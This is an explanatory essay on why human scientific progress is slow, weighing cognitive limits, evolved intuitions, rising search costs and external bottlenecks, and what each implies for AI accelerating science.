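# Why Human Scientific Progress Is Slow, and What Follows for AI

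## What "slow" means and the four explanations on offer

Scientific discovery means finding out how the world behaves through observation, experiment and reasoning, and recording the results so that other people can build on them. Humans have had brains of modern size for about 300,000 years, but writing for only a little over 5,000 and standing institutions for experiment for fewer than 400. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and AI researchers have all tried to explain why discovery took so long to get going and why it does not go faster now. The question now has practical importance because AI developers expect their systems to speed science up, and how much they can do so depends on what makes it slow.

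### From modern brains to organised experiment

The oldest fossils assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Burnt flint tools from the same layer date them to about 315,000 years ago, plus or minus 34,000, according to *The 315,000-Year-Old Homo sapiens Face Is Not One Person* (2026). The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) puts their brain volume at around 1,400 millilitres, which is within the range of people alive today.

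The human brain reached its modern shape later than its modern size. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to compare the inner surfaces of twenty fossil skulls from different periods. The early ones were elongated. The rounder shape of living people developed gradually and reached its present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, roughly when archaeologists see behaviour becoming modern. Twenty skulls is a small sample for 300,000 years, and the shape of a braincase is indirect evidence about thought. Still, there are two reasonable dates for "the modern brain", one for size and one for shape. Older accounts often merge them. Pinker (1997), in *The brain's versatile toolbox*, put both at 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, which is now far too late for size.

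The earliest known writing appeared in Sumer, in what is now Iraq, around 3400 BC. Brown (2021), in *Where Did Writing Come From?*, describes an early tablet that lists food rations. Something like notation may have existed long before. Saarland University's *Signs on Stone Age objects* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 marks on some 260 objects, 34,000 to 45,000 years old, have an information density resembling that of the first Sumerian accounting tablets. Sproat and Núñez, in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, object that the two sets would look alike simply because both consist of short sequences, and that nobody compared the marks with plain decoration. This dispute doesn't affect the timeline, because everyone agrees that signs for spoken language are only about 5,000 years old.

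Organised experiment is far younger. Students of Galileo founded an academy of experiment in Florence in 1657, and it lasted about ten years. The Royal Society in London, which still exists, first met on 28 November 1660. Its founders wanted a college for "Physico-Mathematicall Experimentall Learning" (Science Museum Group, *The Royal Society*). By 1662 it had a Curator of Experiments, Robert Hooke, and in 1665 its secretary started a journal. The members were lawyers, merchants, physicians and landowners. Science became a profession later still, and the Society began sending papers to referees only in 1832.

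Counting from when human brains reached their modern size, about 98 percent of the species' history passed before anyone wrote. Counting from when they reached their modern shape, the gap is still at least 30,000 years. A change in the brain therefore can't explain why discovery sped up in the seventeenth century. The brain's limits could still explain why discovery was slow all along, and a species with better brains might have gone from stone tools to the Royal Society in a tenth of the time.

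### Slow compared with what?

People who call science slow have different comparisons in mind, and they often talk past each other for that reason.

The most familiar way to judge the speed of scientific progress is to compare it with earlier periods. Progress today is far faster than in the Stone Age or even the Middle Ages, but whether it is faster than in the early twentieth century is open to dispute. The blog post *Science slow down* (2025) grants that 1985 feels much further from 1945 than today feels from 1985, but treats the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as exceptional. People can discover how electricity works only once, and one run of discoveries on that scale does not guarantee another.

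Others compare discoveries with the number of people looking for them. James Evans, a professor at the University of Chicago, argues that there are far more scientists than there used to be, and that they publish much faster, but that progress hasn't increased to match. Economists call progress per researcher *research productivity*. A field can keep up its old pace even when its research productivity falls sharply, if it keeps hiring more researchers.

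A more demanding standard compares a field's progress with what an ideal reasoner could have concluded from the evidence already available, rather than with history. An ideal reasoner is an imaginary thinker who draws every conclusion the evidence supports, without error or delay. By this standard, a field is slow whenever its existing evidence supports an answer that no one has noticed.

The last comparison is with the fastest discovery that physics would allow any mind with any equipment to achieve. The gap between human ability at discovery and that limit is *headroom*. Nobody has measured it. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, suggests that it is large, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The reasoning is that humans fill the niche because they got there first. Evolution works in small steps, so the first species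 capable of developing technology would probably be only just capable of it. This is a decent argument that humans are near the minimum ability required, but it does not establish how far above that minimum the physical limit lies.

The four standards can give different answers about the same field. Suppose foresters want varieties of a timber tree that survive a root fungus. They found two between 1925 and 1975 and ten between 1975 and 2025, so the field is five times as fast as it was. But it employed 20 people in the first half-century and 400 in the second, so research productivity fell to a quarter of its earlier level. All ten varieties also share a bark trait that anyone would have spotted by comparing a 1978 soil survey with a 1980 planting register, both held in the same library. Compared with an ideal reasoner, then, the foresters are decades late. The comparison with physics is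 the hardest to make. A seedling takes four years to show whether it will live, and the foresters treat that wait as fixed, but for all they know a chemical test on a drop of sap could tell them in an afternoon.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that science is slow because of *cognitive limits*, which are bounds on what one human mind can hold, process or learn. Examples include the size of working memory, the speed of thought and the length of a working life.

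A second view attributes slow progress more to the mind's history than to its size. *Environmental fit* is the match between a mind and the conditions that shaped it. According to this view, human minds fit the life of foragers but not scientific discovery. Pinker gives the example of students who have taken physics but still expect a ball swung on a string to keep moving in a curve after it is released.

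Another explanation is that discoveries now take more resources. *Search cost* is the time, people and money spent on candidate ideas before a good one turns up. If earlier generations took the ideas that were easy to find, search cost rises however clever the searchers are.

The remaining explanation attributes slow progress to apparatus, culture and institutions rather than to the thinker. Its central idea is the *external bottleneck*, a step that thinking alone cannot speed up, such as a clinical trial, a telescope's schedule or an approval. Some of its defenders also credit these surroundings with most of what looks like human cleverness. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes the theory that fairly weak individual intelligence, working across a whole population over many generations, produces techniques "far more sophisticated than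 any single genius could invent". *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* also gives much of the credit to methods and tools that people have built up over time.

All four explanations can be partly true, and in practice they overlap. Writing is part of people's surroundings, but it helps by relieving a cognitive limit, since someone who records rations on a tablet doesn't have to remember them. Evans's complaint that scientists have more papers than they can read could be put down to the difficulty of searching or to the limits of the reader. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each constraint slows progress than to ask which explanation is correct.

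### Removing one constraint at a time

We can compare the four explanations by asking, for each one, how much faster discovery would go if that constraint disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose the 400 foresters from the earlier example work in four teams, each trying one candidate at a time. A team spends a year choosing a candidate and four years waiting for the seedlings, and on average one candidate in four survives. A success therefore takes a team four rounds of five years, or twenty years, and the four teams together produce one every five years.

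| What changes | Years per success, per team | Speed-up of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1 |
| Choosing takes no time, but the choices are no better | 16 | 1.25 |
| The first choice is always right, but still takes a year | 5 | 4 |
| The first choice is always right and takes no time | 4 | 5 |
| Seedlings give their answer at once | 4 | 5 |
| Funding doubles the number of teams | 20 | 2 |

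Faster thinking saves very little time here, but better thinking saves a great deal because it removes whole rounds of waiting. Better thinking may therefore shrink an external bottleneck that looks immovable, even though the trees grow no faster. The gains also do not simply add up. Perfect, instant choice and instant seedlings would each make the process in the example five times faster, but together they would reduce its duration to zero.

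The table doesn't show whether poor reasoning caused the three failures. If the soil survey and the planting register were in the library, a better thinker would have skipped the trees that failed. If those documents didn't exist and no other evidence identified the good candidate, even the best thinker would have had to search by trial and error, because the only way to learn which tree survives is to plant it. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about which of these two situations is more common.

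### What each view implies for AI

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI leaders have predicted a century of progress in the next decade, a tenfold speed-up. They question whether AI will speed up science so readily. No single row of the foresters' table reaches a tenfold speed-up. Real fields will have different numbers, but the example shows why a large speed-up in one stage of research can make little difference to the whole. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman cites an estimate from early users that the AI system Kosmos does six months of research in a day. If the foresters used it only to do their present planning faster, each year of choosing would shrink to two days, and a success would take a team sixteen years and about a week.

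If cognitive limits are the main constraint on scientific progress, we should still expect AI to have a large effect, because software can hold more in memory than a person, run faster and work without retiring. The size of the effect would then depend on how far AI can exceed human cognitive abilities, which is not yet known.

The explanation that discoveries are getting harder to find suggests a more mixed forecast for AI. AI helps by acting as a very large number of extra researchers. But if each discovery takes more effort than the one before, a single increase in researchers brings a burst of results and then a slowdown, and only continued growth in their number keeps up the pace. The forecast improves if AI also reduces the effort of searching by picking better candidates.

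The view from apparatus and institutions predicts the smallest speedup from AI, at least from AI that only thinks. *Science slow down* argues that people from the software industry underrate how hard physical infrastructure is, and that clever or brute-force shortcuts do not always exist. Someone who holds this view could still expect a big acceleration from AI that builds instruments and runs laboratories, or from governments that rewrite their approval rules, but only as fast as the construction and legislation could be completed.

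Unlike the other three explanations, environmental fit can support opposite forecasts. One reading, which favours fast AI progress, is that humans do science with mental abilities that evolved for tracking game and judging neighbours. If so, a system designed for scientific problems from the start could surpass human scientists without being much more generally intelligent. Bostrom's remark about the first species over the threshold also suggests this.

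The discouraging reading starts from the same premise. If a mind's abilities always fit the conditions that shaped it, then an AI system's abilities will fit its training. Developers train these systems largely on human writing, which carries human intuitions, and on tasks whose answers somebody can check. Such a system could be excellent at problems of that kind and poor at choosing a question that will take ten years to answer, much as a skilled tracker may be poor at mechanics. Whether AI avoids the limitation humans have would then depend on whether anyone can build a training environment that resembles discovery.

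It is also uncertain how poorly suited human minds are to science. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could not see why foragers should have brains capable of philosophy. Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that foragers already relied on reasoning about cause and effect to trap animals and make poisonous plants edible, and that metaphor lets their descendants apply the same faculties to abstract subjects. A graph, for instance, turns an equation into a shape that people can inspect by eye. If such devices have already made up for most of the misfit, a mind made for science would have less of an advantage over human scientists than the hopeful reading implies.

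## The view that human minds are too slow and too small for the task

The simplest explanation for slow science is that people think slowly and cannot keep much in mind at once. Slow thinking delays a choice, while a small memory can make the choice worse, and bad choices lose the foresters far more time than slow ones. The limits on memory probably harm science more than slow thinking does, although the best-known measurements are of speed.

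### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast information passes through a person, from the senses to action. They count it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits single out one possibility among 2^10, or about a thousand. For a given task, the information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

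Here H(A) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If the person makes no mistakes, this second observer can predict every action, and H(A|C) is zero. Variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key, don't count.

Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is 2 words or about 10 characters a second. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit, because readers can often guess the next letter. If all the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five or six bits. With Shannon's estimate, the typist's rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.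 Expert typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that finger speed is not what limits the typist, because tasks that need no quick movement give much the same rate. In one of them, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The record holder in 2023 studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second.

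| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube (record holder) | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects in drawings | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits per second is a round number for a range from about 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister expect many of their figures to be right only to within a factor of two. Their figure for speech is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second for words rather than sounds. Several of the rates also come from champions. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford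 and colleagues (2016) used a different method, varying how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise what to process, at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

The senses take in far more than this. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million to one. This ratio is weaker evidence about science than it looks, because it compares the most that an eye could carry with what a person uses, and a chemist reading a thermometer doesn't need most of what the eye can carry.

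The estimate of what a person can learn in a lifetime is more relevant. A hundred years contain about 3.2 billion seconds, so someone who took in 10 bits every second, without sleeping, would acquire 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's pace, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections between a brain's neurons could store some 50 terabytes, so time limits what a person can learn far more than storage does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that by the age of 20 a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, at most a thousandth of what a large language model trains on. That comparison doesn't wholly favour the model, since the person has learned to reason from far less text.

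### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in *The New York Times* (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But Sauerbrei also called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and most scientific work is of that kind.

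A stronger version of the objection is that people learn unconsciously from everything they see, so a geologist who has looked at ten thousand rocks knows more than they could have learned at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister answer with experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If it adapted perfectly, it learned to expect lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reply for the development of eyesight but a much weaker one for the geologist, who has to tell many kinds of rock apart. Nobody has measured how much information that skill contains.

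The rate also may not be fixed. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that the evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices, such as which key to press. They had people follow a moving target, counted only the information needed to correct for surprises, and found that the rate rose with the difficulty of the task. People may often work below their capacity because the task doesn't require more effort.

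Bits per second do not measure the quality of an idea, which is the more serious problem with using them to explain why science is slow. A true sentence and a false one can carry the same number of bits. Suppose a scientist publishes 100 papers of 5,000 words each over forty years. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 2.5 million bits. Zheng and Meister's typist could copy them out in about 70 hours, less than a thousandth of the roughly 80,000 hours in forty years of full-time work. The scientist spends the rest of those hours finding out what to write.

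A few bits can also convey a lot of meaning. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits per second are a rate of high-level choices, and that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. When one chemist tells another to repeat a reaction without water, the sentence is short because both know how to dry a solvent. Jiang adds that the measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out faster thought that is never expressed in behaviour.

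Throughput therefore limits how much evidence a person can read and how many alternatives they can consider, but not how good the best alternative is. Ten times the throughput would bring roughly ten times the discoveries only in a field where reading and considering alternatives take up nearly all the time.

### One thought at a time

People's slowness would matter less if they could think about many things at once. Meister told Scientific American that with 1,000 parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between input and output would be much smaller. But conscious thought seems to be serial. In a typical experiment, a person presses one key on hearing a tone and another on seeing a light. When the light follows the tone closely, the response to the light is delayed, as if it had to wait in a queue. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*.

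Chess is a more familiar example. To choose a move, a player imagines a line of play several moves ahead, judges the resulting position, and goes back to try another line. A player who could follow all the lines at once would have a large advantage, especially with the clock running. But according to research Zheng and Meister cite, even grandmasters examine them one at a time.

Nobody knows what in the brain causes this, but a shortage of neurons seems unlikely. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, has enough for 5,000 fruit fly brains. Zheng and Meister suspect that humans inherited the limit from animals whose brains had only one body to steer. If they are right that the brain's hardware is adequate, the limit comes from how the brain is organised, and an artificial system need not share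 that limit.

It's less clear how much the serial limit slows science as a whole, because scientists already work in parallel. A thousand chess players could likewise each analyze one line and report their verdicts. Dividing the work this way fails when the parts only make sense together. If the value of one line depends on what another player has found, someone has to hold both findings in mind.

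### About four things at once

Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has a small capacity. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller put it at about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything that memory treats as a single unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to someone who sees only digits, but one to someone who sees a year. Nelson Cowan later argued that the true figure is nearer four, because people in the earlier tests could silently repeat the items or group them.

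Holding four items in mind is easier than working out how four quantities depend on one another. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested the second ability in 2005 with bar graphs of invented data. Each graph showed an *interaction*, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a similar task about buying cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. Freshness and flavour then interact. If the difference between chocolate and carrot itself depends on whether the cakes have icing, three variables interact, and nobody can interpret the graph correctly while ignoring one of them. The task is a suitable test because people can't make it easier by splitting it into parts.

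Halford's participants were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* also gives the limit in this experiment as about four. Many things scientists study, including diseases, ecosystems and economies, have more than four interacting causes. If the result carries over from graphs about cakes to real research, nobody can grasp such a system whole, and everyone who studies one works with a simplified version.

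The obvious reply is that scientists do not work only in their heads. Writing, mathematics and computers have made small memories much less of a handicap. Xie and Alanwar give an example from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean, in which mathematicians build new definitions out of older ones. Replacing every term in a definition with its own definition, all the way down, would make the text grow exponentially with the number of layers. As written, the definitions stay about the same length however many layers lie beneath them. A working memory of four chunks is therefore enough if each chunk can stand for a hundred pages. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that good notation works "by relieving the brain of all unnecessary work".

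Graphs help in a similar way. According to *Flexibility in data interpretation*, readers may take in a relation among many data points as a single visual feature, for example by seeing acceleration in how steeply a curve bends. However, *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* notes plenty of evidence that people misread graphs. Computers help even more, since a statistical program can fit a model with fifty interacting variables in a few seconds.

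These aids almost completely solve the problem of storing information, but they do less to help people put it together. Someone has to notice that an idea deserves a name before a mathematician can use its definition as one chunk. A program can fit fifty variables only after someone has thought of measuring them, and then someone has to make sense of the result. The foresters' library had preserved both the soil survey and the planting register, but no one had both documents in mind at the same time.

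### One lifetime and no copies

Other limits arise because each mind belongs to one person. A biologist who starts running a laboratory at 33, after spending most of those years learning, has 35 years to use that knowledge before retiring at 68. The preparation tends to lengthen as a field accumulates results, a problem known as the burden of knowledge. People also read non-fiction at only about 238 words a minute, by Xie and Alanwar's figures. At that rate, a 6,000-word paper takes 25 minutes to read, and a million such papers would take about 210 years of full-time reading.

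When a biologist retires, most of their skill disappears. Jiang explains that even a perfect implant could not simply copy a pianist's ability into another person's brain, because the pattern of activity would have to match the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes. Much laboratory work is physical in the same way. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge might be easier to transfer, but for now it has to be taught. Developers, by contrast, can copy a trained AI model, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file.

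Teaching is slow because speech is slow. If people take in and give out information at roughly the same rate, an expert would need about thirty years to recite everything learned in thirty years, so experts leave nearly everything out. Xie and Alanwar describe the research paper as a form of compression that turns a branching search into a linear story and drops the failed experiments. They report tests of a fuller format that gives AI agents the raw evidence and the abandoned lines of work. Accuracy in answering questions about the research rose from 72 to 94 percent, but success in reproducing the results rose only from 57 to 64 percent, so lost detail is only part of what makes other people's work hard to repeat.

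The alternative to a bigger mind is a bigger team, where the limits on communication matter most. Two people can know twice as much as one, but each finds out only what the other thinks to mention. A forester who has read the soil survey and a colleague who has read the planting register might share an office for years without ever discussing what they know about bark.

### What a faster or larger mind would gain

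If these limits are real, we should ask what a mind without them would do better. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* approaches this through research on human experts. Novices reason through their options, often badly, because they don't know which facts matter. Experts often see at once what to do because they have built up *mental representations*, stored patterns they use to understand a situation and predict what will happen next.

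One of Sotala's examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The fire had been in a basement that he didn't know existed. He had felt that something was wrong because the scene didn't match his memory of many earlier fires, although he could not have explained this at the time.

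On this account, a larger mind could build models that draw on more data and pick up features that people miss. It could also follow several lines of inquiry at once. Sotala describes how Bill Flack, a volunteer in a forecasting tournament, estimated whether tests would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Flack looked into whether polonium would survive that long, then considered who might have put it there, including people who wanted to frame Israel after Arafat's death. Each possibility needed its own research, and a person who pursues one can easily lose sight of the rest. Software can start a separate process for each and pass the findings to a main process that combines them. This would ease both the limit of working on one thing at a time and the difficulty of combining what different minds know.

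Greater speed alone would have limited benefit, because people develop good representations only when they practise and find out how they did. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or poorly. Those listed as performing well include physicists, astronomers, mathematicians and weather forecasters, who learn within a day or so whether their forecasts were right. Behavioural researchers and intelligence analysts are listed as performing poorly. Analysts may never learn whether a judgement was correct, however fast they think.

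A domain can also be too chaotic for anyone to learn. In a weather model, for instance, small measurement errors grow over time, and predicting further ahead may require exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. The best forecasters in Flack's tournament were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away, even though both groups had ordinary human brains.

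The foresters are somewhere in the middle of Shanteau's list. Their feedback is clear, but even a mind a thousand times faster would have to wait four years for it. While waiting, that mind could read every planting record in every forestry library, which no forester would live long enough to do.

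## The view that human minds were adapted to a different environment

On this view, natural selection never favoured discovery as such, and whatever talent humans have for it is a by-product of other abilities. Selection preserves traits that help their owners leave descendants, and discovery seldom does that. Noticing a snake in time might have helped a forager raise more children than the neighbours, but working out why the moon changes shape would not have. Even a fast mind with a large memory could be poor at science if the things it found easy were not the ones science requires.

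In *The Origin of Science*, Liebenberg (2021) rejects this view but collects several statements of it. Wallace wrote in 1870 that a brain one and a half times the size of a gorilla's would have met all of a forager's needs, and concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich argued in 2013 that selection probably favoured minds that treat the background as constant, so that a sudden change, such as an approaching leopard, stands out. Such a mind would be slow to notice gradual changes, and much of what scientists study changes gradually.

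### A world slow enough for slow thought

Zheng and Meister argue that people can manage on ten bits per second because their ancestors settled in an ecological niche where the world moves slowly enough. People usually need even less than that, because their surroundings seldom change so fast. Snails live in a still slower world, where their pace serves them well, but they are too slow to cross a highway safely. Zheng and Meister expect machines thinking at thousands of bits per second to take over the roads one day, leaving humans as out of place there as snails are now.

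Zheng and Meister admit that their answer is close to a tautology, since any species that still exists must have been fast enough to survive. A test would compare species whose environments change at different speeds, and hardly anyone has tried this. From published recordings of a tethered fly trying to turn, Zheng and Meister calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second. That figure covers only one dimension of flight, and a free fly may have a higher rate. If a fly's total rate were also below ten bits per second, that would count against the explanation, because a fly's environment changes faster than a human's.

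Zheng and Meister suspect that people think one thought at a time because early brains had only one body to steer. The first animals with nervous systems probably followed smells towards food, and would have gained nothing from working out a thousand paths at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought reuses the brain circuits that steered the body, and is a kind of movement through abstract concepts. As evidence, they note that the cerebellum, a brain region long known for controlling movement, also has compartments devoted to thinking. They also point to memory champions, who memorise a string of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the digits along the route.

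Both facts fit the idea of reuse, but neither shows that reuse causes the limit. The champions' method may work simply because people remember places well. If the idea is right, though, a scientist weighing five theories is using brain systems that evolved for choosing which way to swim.

### What comes naturally

Philosopher of science Robert McCauley's *Why Religion Is Natural, and Science Is Not* (2012) and biologist Lewis Wolpert's earlier *The Unnatural Nature of Science* focus more on what people find easy to think than on how fast they think. In McCauley's central term, a mental ability is *maturationally natural* if nearly every child acquires it while growing up, without instruction, and it then works quickly, automatically and mostly unconsciously. Examples are reading emotion in a face and understanding speech. By age six or seven, these abilities have given children everywhere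 a rough physics, biology and psychology.

Some abilities, such as reading or riding a bicycle, become just as effortless through long practice. McCauley calls these natural in a different sense, because people have to work at them and they often depend on artefacts. In *Explanatory Modesty* (2014), he adds that being universal is not enough to make something maturationally natural. Almost everybody believes that the sun rises in the east, but people learn this as a fact and can easily put it into words. He also does not claim that maturationally natural abilities are innate.

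Science is unnatural in this sense partly because many of its claims are counterintuitive, such as that the ground is moving, that a solid table is mostly empty space, and that one species can turn into another. Its methods don't come easily either. People make systematic mistakes with probabilities and "if" statements, which is why schools have to teach mathematics and logic. Even experts make mistakes when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar form. Training does not switch off the natural systems, so their answers keep intruding. McCauley concludes that science depends on institutions that make up for the weaknesses of individual scientists, and that a society without them could lose science.

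### Intuitions that survive training

Psychologists can test the claim that natural answers keep intruding. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, with four kinds of statement in each. In astronomy, for example, "The moon revolves around the Earth" is true according to both a child's intuition and science, and "The sun revolves around the moon" is false according to both. "The sun revolves around the Earth" is true only according to intuition, and "The Earth revolves around the sun" only according to science. If science lessons overwrite the intuition, students should find all four kinds equally easy.

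| Subject | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time when they conflict (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
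| Heat | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

The students did worse on the conflicting statements in every subject and took longer over them. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the delay was statistically reliable in all of the ten subjects but inheritance. So it seems that even students who knew the right answer had to overrule a wrong one. A larger version of the study, with 150 students, followed in 2012, according to Scientific American.

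The table's rows on fractions and physiology are better evidence than those on evolution and mechanics. On evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than chance when intuition and science disagreed, so many of them had probably never learned the scientific theory, in which case their answers don't show that the intuition survived learning it. A few statements are also debatable. The answer key counts "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists of hot gas and soot, so a well-informed student might hesitate.

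Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the conflict by giving 138 students a tutorial that corrected common misconceptions about life or matter. Afterwards the students judged the counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. The paper also reviews studies in which professional scientists show the same lag. Biologists, for instance, are slower to agree that plants are alive than that animals are. But a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does, so nobody has yet shown that the lag persists for the questions a scientist works on.

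A half-second delay makes no difference to a researcher who has a week to think. The result matters for the pace of science only if the same intuitions also influence which hypotheses researchers think of, and a timed true-or-false test can't measure that. Major changes of theory have often taken a century. Persistent intuitions could be part of the reason, but so could a lack of instruments or data.

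### Hunters with hypotheses

Natural selection may have favored something close to scientific discovery after all, if tracking an animal takes the kind of reasoning that scientists use. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues this in *The roots of scientific reasoning*, based on Liebenberg's fieldwork among the !Xõ, who hunt in the Kalahari desert in southern Africa.

The hunters go out in groups of two to four and shoot arrows coated with a poison from beetle larvae. The poison takes between 6 and 48 hours to work, so they spend most of a hunt following a wounded animal they cannot see. On stony ground the only traces may be a shifted pebble or a bent blade of grass. The hunters suggest what the animal did and where it is heading, and argue about whether each suggestion fits what they know of the animal and the land. They act on the best suggestion and keep looking for signs for or against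 it. For example, faint marks in the dust on a windy day might remind one tracker of a wildebeest's gait, until someone remembers a zebra nearby the previous afternoon and the group has a second hypothesis to consider.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. It means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true, judged by such things as its simplicity and its fit with one's other beliefs. Carruthers thinks the principles behind it are largely innate. Adults do little to teach tracking. Boys practise by themselves on the trails of insects and lizards near the camp, and they listen to hunting stories that they couldn't follow unless they already grasped why one explanation is better than another.

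Carruthers lists four things that a tracker and a scientist both need: the basic understanding of physics, biology and psychology that children develop, a language in which to combine these kinds of knowledge, enough imagination to come up with hypotheses, and a sense of which hypothesis is best. Language matters because a tracker can interpret a scuff mark, for example, only by connecting the shape of a hoof with the way sand moves. Carruthers is unsure how the ability to choose between hypotheses evolved, but hunting may have favoured it. A good hunter's family eats no better than anyone else's, because foragers usually share meat equally, but good hunters win respect, and there is evidence that they father more children.

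Carruthers stops short of calling tracking a science, because a hunter wants to kill one particular animal and a scientist wants to understand nature in general. Liebenberg does call it a science, and says that it takes fundamentally the same intellectual abilities as modern physics and that people may have practised it more than 100,000 years ago. That would solve Wallace's puzzle, because foragers would have needed their large brains. Liebenberg adds that Kalahari trackers have used handheld computers in modern research and have co-authored scientific papers.

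If the ability is that old, its age can't explain why science arrived so late. Carruthers attributes the delay mostly to things outside the individual mind. People had to make understanding nature a goal and have the leisure to pursue it. They also needed printing, instruments and a habit of open debate. The main mental change was a new belief that experiments are a good way to choose between theories. He concedes that mathematics is a difficulty for his claim that people are born with nearly everything science requires. If learning mathematics changes how a person reasons at a basic level, that claim would be a considerable exaggeration.

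Liebenberg's fieldwork is good evidence that living trackers form and test hypotheses, but weaker evidence that people did so 100,000 years ago. Carruthers acknowledges finding no direct evidence that trackers prefer simpler hypotheses, though he is very confident that they do. More importantly, trackers learn within days whether a guess was right, and they can build their guesses from familiar causes such as thirst, fear, and a hoof striking sand. A physicist can't get the idea that space is curved from everyday experience.

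Carruthers and McCauley can therefore both be largely right. Ordinary people can test a hypothesis once they have it, but true hypotheses in physics or biology are often hard to think of and hard to believe. Carruthers better explains when science began, since human nature didn't change in the seventeenth century, while McCauley better explains why science is still hard to learn.

### Is the contrast between natural and unnatural fair?

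McCauley argues by comparing science with religion, which he thinks comes easily to people because it involves agents with beliefs and wishes. Smith (2012), in *Science and Religion, Natural and Unnatural*, objects that McCauley compares unlike things. Many children can say their prayers and few can explain Einstein, but many can also recite the multiplication table and would struggle to explain the Christian doctrine of the Trinity. Smith complains that McCauley counts everything from sun gods to the catechism as religion but only modern Western theory as science, which is bound to make religion look common and science rare.

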